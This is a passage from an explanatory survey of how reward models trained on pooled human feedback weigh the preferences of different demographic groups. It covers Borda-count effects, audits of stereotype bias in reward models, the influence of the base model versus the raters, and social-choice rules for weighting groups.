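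Nobody's preferences changed between those two cases, so a developer who chooses which responses to show helps decide which group wins, probably without knowing it. Shirali and colleagues prove their version of this result for Direct Preference Optimization, but the same reasoning applies to an explicit reward model.

The Borda theorem relies on unlimited data, pairs picked uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each response any score at all. None of this holds exactly in practice:

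- Datasets are finite, and random error is largest for the smallest groups.
- Pairs come from whatever the developer's language models happen to write. Shirali and colleagues handle this by measuring each response against the mix of responses that raters actually saw.
- A real reward model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so it cannot set each score separately. It may carry the majority's taste from one topic to another.

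The theorem is better read as describing the goal of pooled training than as predicting any particular score. In a small simulation, though, Siththaranjan and colleagues found that the learned scores closely followed the Borda count. They gave half of the simulated raters a strong liking for certain options and the other half no liking for them. Those options had the highest average value, but the reward model ranked them well below options that everyone moderately liked.

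### Strong preferences and weak ones

A Borda count reflects which option wins each comparison, but not how much the result matters to the rater. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college, trained on feedback from mostly well-off users. Those users would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. If 80% of users are well-off and each loses one unit of value from the information, while each of the others gains ten, including it benefits users by 1.2 units on average. But it loses 80% of the comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

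The same thing can happen with responses A and B. If the minority made up 30% of the raters, A would win 52% of the comparisons and score higher, but the average of the two groups' score gaps, weighted by group size, would slightly favor B. Averaging the gaps assumes that a gap of 2.20 means the same strength of feeling in both groups, which comparisons alone cannot establish.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that even with unlimited anonymous comparisons, no method can always identify the response with the highest average value. But pooling gives the right order when people's deviations from the average are random and follow the same pattern for every response. Careless clicking might fit that description, but disagreement between religious and secular raters would not, because it is concentrated on the responses that mention faith.

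PRISM's sliders record some of the missing information, but developers can easily discard it. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), which trains models on PRISM, converts the scores into pairs by counting any difference, however small, as a win.

Pooling can also favor a compromise that few people want. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium length. The medium summary wins the Borda count even though its average value is the lowest. It beats each rival only 50.3% of the time, but a policy that maximizes the score would write only medium summaries. They found a similar pattern in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric car. A lukewarm answer ranked first by Borda count, while "not at all likely"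 had the highest average value. They chose this question as an illustration, so it does not show how often the two methods disagree.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average value users could lose in the worst case. They describe the pooled reward as the taste of a "mythical" user whose preferences best explain everybody's choices. If people pick the best possible response over the worst 99.3% of the time, and each person provides one comparison, no training method can guarantee more than about 40% of the average value that the best policy would provide. When people's choices are very consistent, standard RLHF has a worst case at least twice as bad as this limit, and it can get much worse when the policy has to stay close to the starting model. Nash learning, an alternative that looks for a policy that no other policy beats in head-to-head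 comparisons, reaches the limit.

These figures come from cases built to be as bad as possible. They are also an incomplete measure of how minorities fare, since a policy with a high average value can still serve one group badly.

### Groups that one score cannot serve

The limits of a single score are visible in the original example without any theorem. The gap between A and B is one number, and it cannot be 0.85 in A's favor and 2.20 in B's favor at once. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, turned this observation into what they call an impossibility result. For any sufficiently distinctive group,

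distance between the pooled reward model and the group's own ≥ ε × (1 − the group's share) / (4D)

Here ε measures how much the group's preferences differ from those of other groups, and D is an upper limit on the numbers the model uses to represent a response. With two groups, ε is the difference between their probabilities of choosing A, which is 0.6 in the example. The remaining factor is 0.9 for the minority and 0.1 for the majority, so the minimum distance is nine times larger for the minority. A second theorem extends the result from the reward model to the policy.

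The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that computes its score as a weighted sum of fixed features. Real reward models adjust their features during training, so the formula is unsuitable for calculations with real numbers. The result may also not cover a group whose preferences lie between those of two others. The word "impossibility" overstates the result, which rules out a perfect fit for every group, but the misfit could be trivial if the groups nearly agree.

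Chakraborty and colleagues also ran experiments in which they had GPT-4 play raters from two groups with different tastes, then trained a single reward model on the two groups' choices, mixed in various proportions. The last column below, calculated from the two before it, shows the accuracy a developer would see if the test data had the same mix as the training data.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority | Accuracy on the same mix |
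|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67% | 70% | 69% |
| 2:1 | 73% | 49% | 65% |
| 6:1 | 72% | 45% | 69% |
| 10:1 | 72% | 42% | 69% |

Most of the loss in accuracy for the minority occurs by the time the majority outnumbers it two to one. At ten to one, the reward model predicts the minority's preferences less accurately than a coin toss would, yet its overall accuracy is the same as with equal groups. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would have no reason to suspect a problem.

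Simulated raters probably divide more cleanly into groups than real people do, so these numbers may exaggerate the effect of pooling on groups such as Christians and Muslims. As the previous section showed, real demographic groups overlap heavily, so pooling would harm them less, but the harm would also be harder to detect.

In a smaller test with film reviews, 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. The policy trained on the pooled reward produced positive reviews that were too long, while a method that focused on the worse-off group produced reviews that were both short and positive. So pooling can leave a minority's preference unmet even when meeting it would take little away from the majority.

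Evidence from human ratings is scarcer. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training. Nash learning, which ignored group membership, left the worst-served group with a distortion of 1.28, meaning that the best fixed choice for that group would have been 28% more valuable to its members than what they got. Distortion was 1.08 for a policy that was given each person's groups. Nash learning has the best possible worst-case guarantee for the population's average, but Brodkey and colleagues note that this guarantee does not extend to subgroups. In their extreme case, two equally large groups have opposite tastes, and any policy that treats everyone alike provides half of the achievable value.

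A reward model may be able to learn a small group's preferences when it has information about the user. *PAFO* (2026) assumes that a reward model trained on mixed data tends to learn the majority's preferences, even with some of this information. But *P-GenRM* (2026) reports that a personalized reward model did about equally well for large and small clusters of PRISM users. Its accuracy was 65.3% when every sample counted equally and 65.2% when every cluster did. The clusters group people by similar preferences rather than by ethnicity or religion, so this result doesn't show that the model predicted the preferences of Muslims or Hindus well.

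### Choosing a model for other people

In PRISM's third case study, Kirk and colleagues examined how the choice of raters affects everyone else. They say the ideal experiment would train separate language models on feedback from different groups. Instead, they let groups of raters choose among 21 existing models and measured how well the winning model suited other people. The study therefore tests the effect of who chooses the model, but not any further effects that reward-model training might have.

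The researchers compared seven ways of selecting the raters who choose a model. Four drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people at random from the representative US sample. The other three drew 100 people who were all men, all white, or all aged 45 and over. Each group chose the model with the highest average rating among its members. The researchers repeated the draws many times and recorded how well the chosen models suited the whole US sample, people who were not men, people who were not white, and people under 45.

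They measured how well a model suited a population, which they call welfare, in two ways. One is the average rating its members gave the model. The other is how often they rated the model highest when it was shown in the opening turn. The second measure does not depend on people using the slider in the same way, and it gave similar results.

Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that suited people poorly. Groups of 100 men chose worse models for the US sample as a whole than representative groups of 100 did. Groups of 100 white raters appeared to do better than representative groups for the population as a whole, while leaving non-white people worse off.

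A likely explanation for this surprising result is that white people make up most of the US sample, so their favorite model produces high average welfare. A group without the minority's dissenting ratings may identify that favorite more reliably than a mixed group of the same size. A developer who judged rater pools only by average welfare could conclude that excluding non-white raters had improved the model.

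The finding is tentative. Kirk and colleagues warn that the samples are small and that some differences could be noise. As with the model rankings, they also cannot separate the effect of preferences from that of topics. The UK results were similar, as were those from a check that filled in ratings for models participants had not seen.

No way of choosing a single model would have satisfied everyone. The most popular model in the US sample had a 45% chance of being a participant's favorite when it appeared alongside three random others, compared with 25% by pure chance. But people preferred one of the other three more than half the time, and with all 21 models to choose from, the top model's share could only have been lower.

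## Are existing reward models biased, and does the bias come from the raters?

Audits of openly available reward models have found that the models match some groups' opinions better than others', and that their scores can change with the gender or race of a person mentioned in the text. There is much less evidence that the raters caused either problem. A reward model starts as a language model already trained on a vast amount of text, so it can be biased before it learns from any rater's choices. The prompts and responses that developers show raters may also contribute to the bias.

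### Whose opinions do the scores match?

Yang audited seven open reward models, including Beaver, Starling and two called Pythia, and gathered most of the results in the third quarter of 2024. Most of the models date from 2023, which is old for this field. Outsiders cannot run the same test on the private reward models behind commercial chatbots.

The audit treats a reward model as if it were answering a survey. Yang paired each question with each possible answer, recorded the scores, and converted them into shares:

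share of an answer = exp(its score) / (sum of exp(score) over all the answers)

Suppose a survey asks whether adult children should live near their aging parents, and a reward model scores "yes" at 1.2 and "no" at 0.4. With two answers, the Bradley–Terry formula converts these scores into shares, 69% for "yes" and 31% for "no". If 60% of a group answered "yes", the reward model is 9 percentage points away from the group. Yang divides this distance by the largest possible distance and subtracts the result from 1, which gives an alignment of 0.91 on this question. Yang then averages the alignment over all the questions.

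On questions drawn from PRISM, alignment with the respondents as a whole ranged from 0.732 for Beaver to 0.930 for the larger Pythia model. Alignment varied more between reward models than between demographic groups. But some of that range may only reflect the scale of the scores, which can differ between developers' reward models. If another reward model scored the two answers at 6.0 and 2.0, it would rank the same answer higher, but its shares would be 98% and 2% and its alignment would fall to 0.62.

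Ranking the groups within each model partly avoids this problem. Yang ranked 60 groups this way, using 493 questions from Pew's American surveys, and compared the seven models' rankings. The rankings were largely similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was high for income (0.91), political party (0.83) and age (0.8), but only 0.42 for education and 0.3 for ethnicity, so the models did not share an order of ethnic groups.

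The seven reward models matched Southerners with less formal education best. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low. If reward models simply copied their raters, we would instead expect the closest match to be with graduates, since most raters in the early pools with published figures had university degrees. However, it is unclear who supplied the ratings for each of these models.

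Reward models could rank groups in a similar order partly because their scores are nearly flat. A model that gives every answer nearly the same score will have shares close to 50% and 50% on a yes-or-no question. An evenly split group then gets an alignment of 1, and a group in which 90% agree gets 0.6, whichever side it takes. Models with such flat scores would all rank united groups low, even if they hadn't learned any group's opinions. Religious groups and people with strong ideologies may well be more united than average. Adding a dummy model that scores all answers equally would show how much of the ranking this explains.

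Yang also tried to steer the reward models by describing a target group in the prompt in three ways. One was an instruction to answer as if the respondent's sex at birth were, say, female. The effects were very small, and most models matched the target group better without the description, so a developer could not make these models represent Hindus just by stating in the prompt that the user is Hindu.

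### Stereotypes about the people described

The second kind of test has labeled answers. The short version of the bombing question from the first section doesn't include enough information to tell who planted the bomb, but a longer version adds that the Christian man confessed. A reward model can fail by relying on a stereotype or by favoring "unknown" when the evidence is clear. Yang found both failures in the set that includes this question. Beaver tended to prefer stereotyped answers and never preferred "unknown", while the two Pythia models tended to prefer "unknown". Both strong and weak models did worse on questions about disabled people than on those about some other groups, such as women.

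Another test, StereoSet, offers three continuations of a sentence. After "He is an Arab from the Middle East", one continuation describes him as a pacifist, another describes him as a probable terrorist, and the third is about a dog that wants a walk. One of the seven reward models, UltraRM, did well on the first test but consistently preferred the stereotypes in StereoSet.

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) runs StereoSet and other tests on 27 models. It focuses on five that score highly on RewardBench, the standard test of whether a reward model prefers the better response. The table gives the results for one of these five, Skywork-8B, converted to percentages.

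| Type of stereotype | Pairs of sentences | Skywork-8B preferred the sentence that contradicts the stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 36% |
| Profession | 827 | 42% |
| Race | 976 | 57% |
| Religion | 78 | 60% |
| All | 2,123 | 49% |

Skywork looks neutral overall because its opposite leanings cancel out. All five models preferred gender stereotypes, and four preferred stereotypes about people in particular jobs. Four leaned against racial stereotypes. All five leaned against religious stereotypes, but with only 78 pairs, just one model's result was distinguishable from chance. The evidence that leading reward models avoid religious stereotypes is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they prefer gender stereotypes.

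Results from the wider group support the finding on gender. Of 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes, 12 significantly preferred occupational ones, and none significantly preferred the reverse of either. On race, seven preferred stereotypes and seven preferred the reverse. Ghazaryan and Dönmez suggest that current preference data reduce racial and religious stereotypes but not gender and occupational ones. They may be right, but they didn't test this by varying the data. It is also possible that many gender stereotypes, such as the caring mother, don't seem objectionable to raters.

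A reward model can also avoid stereotypes at the expense of relevance. InternLM2-7B, one of the five, preferred an irrelevant sentence to a relevant but stereotyped one in 56% of pairs, while the other four preferred the relevant sentence in 87% to 95% of pairs. But when the researchers added an explicit instruction to continue the text, InternLM2 behaved like the others, and its overall preference for sentences that contradict stereotypes became a slight preference for stereotypes. Auditors who use only one wording can easily mistake its effect for a property of the model.

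Developers can't rely on general benchmarks to find these problems. Among the 24 models with published RewardBench results, higher-scoring models tended to avoid racial and religious stereotypes more, but not gender stereotypes. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) used a different test, built from information about scientific papers, and found unfairness between groups in eight leading reward models. It also reports a possible link between performance and fairness.

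### Changing only who the person is

The WinoGender test compares sentences about a person's job that differ only in a pronoun. The five models Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested did not all favor the same gender. Skywork scored the male version higher in 73% of pairs, while Eurus scored the female version higher in 65%. ArmoRM had no measurable preference on this test but had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five on StereoSet, so a general preference for "he" or "she" is evidently different from a preference for stereotypes.

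In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) put a short statement about the response's writer, such as "I am a woman", in front of a response. They trained reward models on legal advice threads from Reddit, using visitors' votes to determine which reply counted as better. One of these models preferred a reply labeled as a woman's to the identical reply labeled as a man's about 90% of the time, and "I am black" beat "I am white" about 79% of the time. Adding "I am a woman" to the worse of two replies reduced the model's accuracy by 18 percentage points.

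By contrast, reward models trained on Anthropic's early data preferred replies with no statement about gender, and they preferred "I am white" to "I am black". Language models wrote the responses in that dataset and seldom describe themselves by race or gender, so the reward models may have penalized replies that included such statements.

A test by Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, is closer to how people use chatbots because it changes the race or gender of the person in the prompt. The researchers collected requests where neither should make a difference, such as for cooking instructions, and wrote two versions of each. They generated 16 responses to each version and had a newer Skywork reward model score every response under both. They kept only responses without words like "she" or "black" that would need changing, so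 the model scored the same response twice.

The average score was 0.243 higher when the prompt described a white person instead of a Black one, and 0.236 higher when it described a man instead of a woman. The white version got the higher score in 69% of comparisons and the male version in 74%. These results cover only one reward model, two racial groups and two genders.

### When does a difference in scores affect training?

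A constant shift like this doesn't affect most training, because only the differences between scores for the same prompt matter. Demir and colleagues used a common reinforcement learning method that generates several responses to a prompt and compares each score with the average for that prompt. If every score rises by 0.24, the average does too, and the comparisons stay the same.

The shift could arise because reward models learn from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so training never corrects a constant added to all of those responses' scores. The shift would still matter if a developer compared scores across prompts, for example by keeping only conversations that score above some threshold. That filter would remove more conversations with women and Black people.

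But the shift varied somewhat between responses. When the prompt changed from a woman to a man, responses that the language model had written for a man gained 0.379, while those it had written for a woman gained only 0.088, a difference of 0.29. If two such responses scored equally under the woman's prompt, the reward model would favor the one written for a man with a probability of 57% under the man's prompt. This difference remains when responses to the same prompt are compared, so it rewards the policy for tailoring its responses to gender. The same calculation for race gives a difference of 0.18.

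Demir and colleagues then used Skywork's scores to train a small language model that they had first fine-tuned on requests that mentioned no people. Its responses became more helpful, but its yes-or-no decisions differed more between people who were identical except for their demographic group. AI judges also rated its advice and tone as less consistent from person to person. By contrast, the OpenAI study of names described in the first section found that stereotypes became weaker after reinforcement learning. The two results may not conflict, because Demir and colleagues' model treated groups almost identically before this training, so there was little bias to reduce.

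### Reward models for images

Developers also use reward models to improve AI-generated images. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested several of these models by keeping the prompt fixed and adjusting the image generator's random starting noise until the image scored higher.

Optimizing pictures for the reward model PickScore raised the share that a classifier flagged as sexual by 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects. Optimizing for two other reward models, HPS and ImageReward, tended to make the people in the pictures white. After optimization, a classifier labeled more than 80% of the pictures that had originally shown Black people as showing white people, although the prompts did not mention race. The race figures depend on software that guesses race from appearance, but its mistakes probably can't explain changes this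 large.

In a separate test with matched photographs, scores for people at work tracked the share of women in each occupation in US employment statistics. Although such scores reflect the actual workforce, somebody who asks for a picture of a nurse hasn't asked for the most typical nurse. If pictures of women always score higher for that request, the image generator will learn to draw a woman every time.

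Abdel Magid and colleagues list the raters, the prompts, the image generators and the design of the reward model as possible sources of the bias, but they don't try to separate them. Their results do show that bias can arise without preference ratings. CLIP, the older model that PickScore and HPS both started from, matches pictures with text and did not learn from people's choices between pictures. It still generally ranked photographs of Black people last, and when the researchers used it to optimize images, 26% of the images labeled as female changed to male.

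### Bias from the base model

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested how far a text reward model's scores still depend on the language model it started from. Ten leading reward models scored every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama were more favorable to words about individual goals, such as "success" and "freedom". Gemma and Llama had the same leanings before they were made into reward models.

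The researchers then trained their own reward models from both bases on the same roughly 77,000 comparisons. The gap shrank for about the first third of training, then stopped shrinking and never closed. In their experiments, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Even that many were not enough when they used Qwen, a Chinese model, as a third base.

Christian and colleagues studied values, not demographic bias, but the two can be connected. In the earlier example of reference letters for Emily and Greg, "warm" concerns relationships and "brilliant" concerns achievement. A reward model built on Gemma might favor "warm" more than one built on Llama would, even if the same raters had trained both. This would not be gender bias if it favored the word equally for Emily and Greg. Gender bias would require the base model to associate warmth with women in particular, which many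 language models probably do.

The base model's influence is likely to be greatest for small groups. PRISM's participants scored about 49 responses each, so its 31 Muslims would have scored about 1,500 at that rate. A reward model trained only on their ratings would probably reflect its base model much more than their preferences. Comparing it with one trained on the ratings of PRISM's 487 Christians would be misleading, because the two models would differ in how far training had moved them from the base model as well as in whose preferences they had learned.

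Ghazaryan and Dönmez also found signs of the base model's influence. The link between RewardBench scores and avoiding racial stereotypes disappeared when they compared only models from the same base family, so the family predicted stereotype avoidance better than the benchmark did. But families differ in many ways, including their age and the preference data that developers tend to use with them. Models within a family also differ. Skywork-8B and INF-ORM-70B both build on Llama, and INF-ORM's preference data derive from Skywork's, but only Skywork clearly preferred male pronouns.

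### Bias from the preference data

The experiment with "I am a woman" is evidence for the opposite view. Before training, the base models that Kumar and colleagues tested had different preferences. One strongly preferred "I am white" to "I am hispanic", for example, and another preferred the reverse. After training on the Reddit data, they all favored "woman" over the other gender labels and "black" over the other racial ones.

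This need not contradict Christian and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. A statement at the beginning of a reply is a conspicuous cue that a reward model can quickly learn to use in training, while a general preference for words about love or freedom is spread over a whole vocabulary. Kumar and colleagues also show only that the models came to lean in the same direction, so some influence of the base model may remain. Most likely, pretraining and preference data both matter, in proportions that depend on the bias and on the amount of data.

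Neither study separates the effect of the raters from that of the rest of the preference data. On Reddit, the voters, the questions and the replies all come from the same forums. Perhaps the voters liked advice from women, or replies that opened with a personal detail tended to be better. The contrast with Anthropic's data doesn't show which explanation is right, because that dataset had different raters and prompts, and its responses were machine-written.

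Differences between prompts can cause bias even if all the raters agree. Suppose nearly all the prompts about engineers in a dataset mention men. The reward model then has little evidence about how to score advice to a woman engineer and may rely on what its base model learned. Hiring more women as raters wouldn't fix that unless they also wrote new prompts. Raters are also limited to the responses they are shown. If both draft recommendation letters for Emily call her warm and neither calls her brilliant, raters can't show a preference for "brilliant".

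### Does the size of a group matter?

In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) argue that adding more raters from a group may not reduce bias, which probably comes from pretraining. They asked four language models to rate harmful posts and compared the results with human ratings. In one dataset with raters from many regions, the models agreed least with the largest group, men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa.

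The researchers picked out the cases in which a model's rating differed from every human rating of the same post. They summarized these mismatches in three numbers, which they call the "ghost annotator". They then calculated three similar numbers for each human rater and identified the quarter of raters who were most similar to the ghost. If group membership made no difference, about 25% of every group would be in that quarter. About 21.5% of the young African men were in it, compared with nearly 29% of women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania.

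There are good reasons not to put much weight on this result:

- The models had not learned from these raters. The researchers only prompted them, so the size of a group in the dataset had no way of affecting the match.
- "Largest" means 169 people, when the next group, young women from Western Europe, had 167.
- With 169 people, the standard error of the share is about 3 percentage points, so 21.5% is not far from the expected 25%.
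- The pattern was consistent only when the researchers built the ghost from other datasets. When they built it from the ratings of the same posts, the figure for young African men ranged from 13% to 27%, depending on the model.

Lai and colleagues reasonably present pretraining as a hypothesis. Their study doesn't rule out that adding raters from a group to the training data would help.

### Changing the raters and keeping the text

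To measure the raters' influence, researchers have to change the raters and keep everything else the same. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) came closest to this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate the toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities of responses from a common pool of 1,761, all on gender-related topics. They then trained separate language models on ratings from women and men, from liberals and conservatives, and from white and Black participants, using equal numbers of ratings within each pair.

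Models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic responses than those trained on men's. Models scored higher for emotional awareness when trained on ratings from liberal rather than conservative participants, or from white rather than Black participants. An AI model scored the responses. The table compares the gender effect with the effects of other choices in the same study.

| Change | Reduction in toxicity score |
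|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 0.035 |
| Five-point ratings instead of two-point ones | 0.044 |
| Keeping every rating instead of taking a majority vote | 0.084 |
| Training on all the ratings instead of none | 0.242 |

Replacing male raters with female raters had less than half the effect of replacing a majority vote with the full set of ratings. The choice of raters mattered relatively more for emotional awareness, where the gap was 0.049 between liberal and conservative raters and 0.046 between white and Black raters, compared with a 0.083 gain from training on the full set of ratings.

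The experiment has some weaknesses as a test of the raters' influence. Each person rated only five responses, so the groups mostly judged different items from the common pool. Ali and colleagues got consistent results with seven base models, but all seven learned from the same people. A new sample of women and men might give different results. Participants also rated responses one at a time, so a group's leniency alone might change the training data. Leniency would cancel out if each person compared two responses. The researchers also didn't train a separate reward model, because they used Direct Preference Optimization.

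*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* also changed the raters, this time within PRISM. Models trained on a panel chosen to match population quotas were closer to a set of principles from a representative American panel than models trained on all the raters equally. The effect grew with the size of the language model. The result supports choosing participants carefully, but participants wrote their own prompts, so we can't tell whether their judgments or their topics made the difference.

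### How could an experiment isolate the raters' share?

An easy first step would be to audit the raters' choices before training anything. In the letters example, an analyst would count how often raters preferred "warm" for Emily and for Greg. If the raters treated the two candidates alike but the reward model did not, the bias must have come from somewhere else.

In a full experiment, two or more groups of raters would judge the same pairs of responses, and each group would make the same number of judgments. Researchers would then train separate reward models on each group's choices, starting from at least two base models. The table shows an invented result. Each number is the reward model's score for "warm" minus its score for "brilliant" for Emily, minus the same difference for Greg, so zero would mean equal treatment.

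| | Choices from group 1 | Choices from group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First base model | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Second base model | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Here, changing the raters moves the bias by 0.2 and changing the base model moves it by 0.4. In real data the two effects might interact. For example, changing the raters might move the bias with only one of the base models.

The 0.2 difference could still be due to chance in who took part. To check, the researchers would shuffle all the raters into two random groups, train a reward model on each, and repeat this many times. If random groups often differ by 0.2, the experiment has not shown an effect of group membership. The researchers would also need to repeat the training with different random starting points, since two runs on identical data can produce somewhat different reward models.

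Finally, the researchers would vary the text. Each group of raters could supply one set of prompts, and each set of prompts could be paired with two sets of responses, one of ordinary model output and one deliberately varied. Both groups would rate all four combinations. At 10,000 comparisons per group for each combination, the study would need 80,000 comparisons, which would cost at least $80,000 at Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more each. Adding another base model would require no new ratings. Because the base model's influence fades as the data grow, the researchers should also report results for smaller and larger amounts of data.

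Researchers could already do some of this with the shared prompts in Community Alignment, by training reward models on different groups' choices and comparing them with models trained on shuffled groups. The dataset wasn't designed around swapping the person in a prompt, so they would have to run swap tests separately on the finished reward models.

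## How much should each group's preferences count?

An experiment like that could show that a reward model gives little weight to Muslim raters' preferences, but not how much weight it should give them. Any correction requires a target weight, which statistics can't determine.

In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) asked six language models, 30 times each, to invent a chief executive in the United States. Depending on the model, 77% to 100% of the characters were women. Women make up 33.0% of actual US chief executives and 49.8% of US residents, and an equal split between two categories would make them 50%. More data could not settle which of these figures the models should match. Zheng and colleagues argue for the resident population, on the premise that it matters whether the people who live in a country can appear in its imagined roles. When they replaced this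 target with equal shares for every category in tests on ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, individual scores changed by about 0.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the same characters.

A developer can learn from a census that a group makes up 10% of adults, but not whether it should have 10% of the say over a chatbot. Leaving the data alone doesn't avoid the choice. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary pooled training already sets each group's weight through who enters the rater pool. Pooled training also counts comparisons rather than people, so someone who supplies 500 comparisons has ten times the influence of someone who supplies 50. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* corrects for this by dividing each rater's contribution by the number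 of comparisons they made.

### What are the raters there to do?

The right weights depend partly on which job the raters are doing. The first section describes these jobs, which Coyne calls extension, evidence and authority.

Under extension, raters stand in for the designers. OpenAI's researchers wrote that InstructGPT was aligned to their own preferences, and they tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. A developer with this aim needs only enough raters to handle the workload, with one reliable rater per comparison. If Muslim raters disagree with the designers, the designers can overrule them, so there is no need to weight groups.

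When raters' judgments serve as evidence, they tell the designers something the designers don't already know. For factual questions, such as whether a medication dose is correct, expertise helps, and so does adding raters, provided that they judge independently and do better than chance. If each is right 70% of the time, a majority of 5 is right 84% of the time and a majority of 15 about 95%. Background can still matter, because people exposed to a harm may recognize it when others don't. Coyne concludes that this calls for a diverse pool rather than a proportional one. A developer checking for insults to Muslims would want several Muslim raters, even if few Muslims live in the country.

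Raters' answers can also be evidence of what their community thinks, as in an opinion poll. A random sample of about 100 members is enough to estimate a group's opinion to within 10 percentage points, whether the group is 2% or 50% of the population. To describe the whole community, the developer then weights each group by its population share, which is the right weight by definition. The result is only a description, so a developer who learns that 64% of people prefer response A isn't committed to having the model always give that response.

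Under the authority model, raters decide on the public's behalf. Coyne thinks this probably requires a representative panel and a developer who agrees to be bound by its decisions. The panel must also be large enough to include small groups. A random panel of 10 has a 35% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 10% of the population, compared with about 0.5% for a panel of 50.

Coyne recommends different jobs for different questions: extension for the chatbot's tone, evidence for medical facts, and authority for political controversies. Whether to move home for a sick mother has no factual answer, and reasonable people persistently disagree about it. By his account, the designers could settle it themselves or let the public decide. If they let the public decide, they need a rule for weighing people's answers.

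### Four rules for one disagreement

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should choose openly how much each group's preferences count. They recommend using social choice theory, the study of how groups turn conflicting preferences into decisions. They would start with everyone the system affects and choose raters to represent them, perhaps by lot, as in a citizens' assembly, or by election.

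The table applies four rules to the earlier example, in which 90% of people choose response A (hire help) with probability 0.7 and the other 10% choose it with probability 0.1. Each percentage in the table is the chance that someone gets the response they would have chosen.

| Rule | Response | Majority | Minority | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | A | 70% | 10% | 64% |
| Equal weight per group | B | 30% | 90% | 36% |
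| Help the worst-off group, with a single answer | B | 30% | 90% | 36% |
| Even lottery | A or B | 50% | 50% | 50% |

One person, one vote satisfies the most people and needs no demographic categories. The main objection is that the same people can lose every time. Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to accept when people outvoted on one issue have a chance of winning on others, and a religious minority that disagrees with its neighbors about family, marriage and death may never get that chance. The rule also doesn't determine how to choose a winner from more than two responses. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which three standard voting methods produce three different winners, although each method counts every voter equally.

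Giving each group equal weight makes sense if the groups themselves are parties to the decision, as states are in the US Senate. A small group then has as much say as a large one. If 70% of a majority group and 10% of a minority group prefer response A to response B, A's average across the two groups is (0.7 + 0.1)/2, or 0.4, so B wins. But if the minority is 10% of the population, each of its members' votes counts nine times as much as a majority member's, and 64% of people get the response they like less. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) includes an even stronger correction, which weights each group by the share of the population outside it. With only these two groups, the minority gets 90% of the say.

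The worst-off rule picks the response that does best in the group it suits least. The argument for it is that a system everybody uses shouldn't fail some of them nearly every time. Response A suits only 10% of the minority, while response B suits 30% of the majority, so the rule picks B. With two groups and two responses, the rule always agrees with equal weighting, but with three groups it may not. If the groups choose A with probabilities 0.7, 0.7 and 0.2, equal weighting picks A and the worst-off rule picks B.

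*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) objects that the worst-off individuals may belong to a group that does well on average, in which case a rule based on group averages ignores them. If everyone in the example has a fixed preference, answering A disappoints 36% of the population, and three quarters of those people belong to the majority. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a single comparison per rater doesn't reveal how strongly people feel, so it may also be unclear who is worst off.

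A developer could instead set a floor and satisfy as many people as possible above it. If the policy must satisfy at least 30% of each group on average, it can answer A 75% of the time, which satisfies 60% of the majority, 30% of the minority and 57% of people overall. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested floors for individuals, using preferences estimated from 2,387 raters in Community Alignment. Without floors, some people did worse than if the model had chosen at random. Floors prevented this, but average welfare fell as the floors rose, and protecting a few people accounted for most of the fall.

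The even lottery does more for the worst-off group than any single answer can. If the policy answers A with probability x, it suits 0.3 + 0.4x of the majority and 0.9 − 0.8x of the minority. These are equal when x is 0.5, and any other value leaves one group below 50%. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) points out that a lottery also reflects the lack of consensus, which a fixed answer can't do. But someone who asks for advice about their mother gets an answer chosen at random, and two siblings who ask the same question may get opposite advice.

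Not every lottery protects minorities. Halpern and colleagues explain that Nash learning without a drift penalty mixes responses only when no single response beats all the others, so here it would always pick A. Another method draws one rater at random and follows that person's choice, which gives A 64% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in their model, nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences under this method. But they also show that it can do very badly when a few people care intensely and most lean slightly the other way.

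### Redrawing the groups

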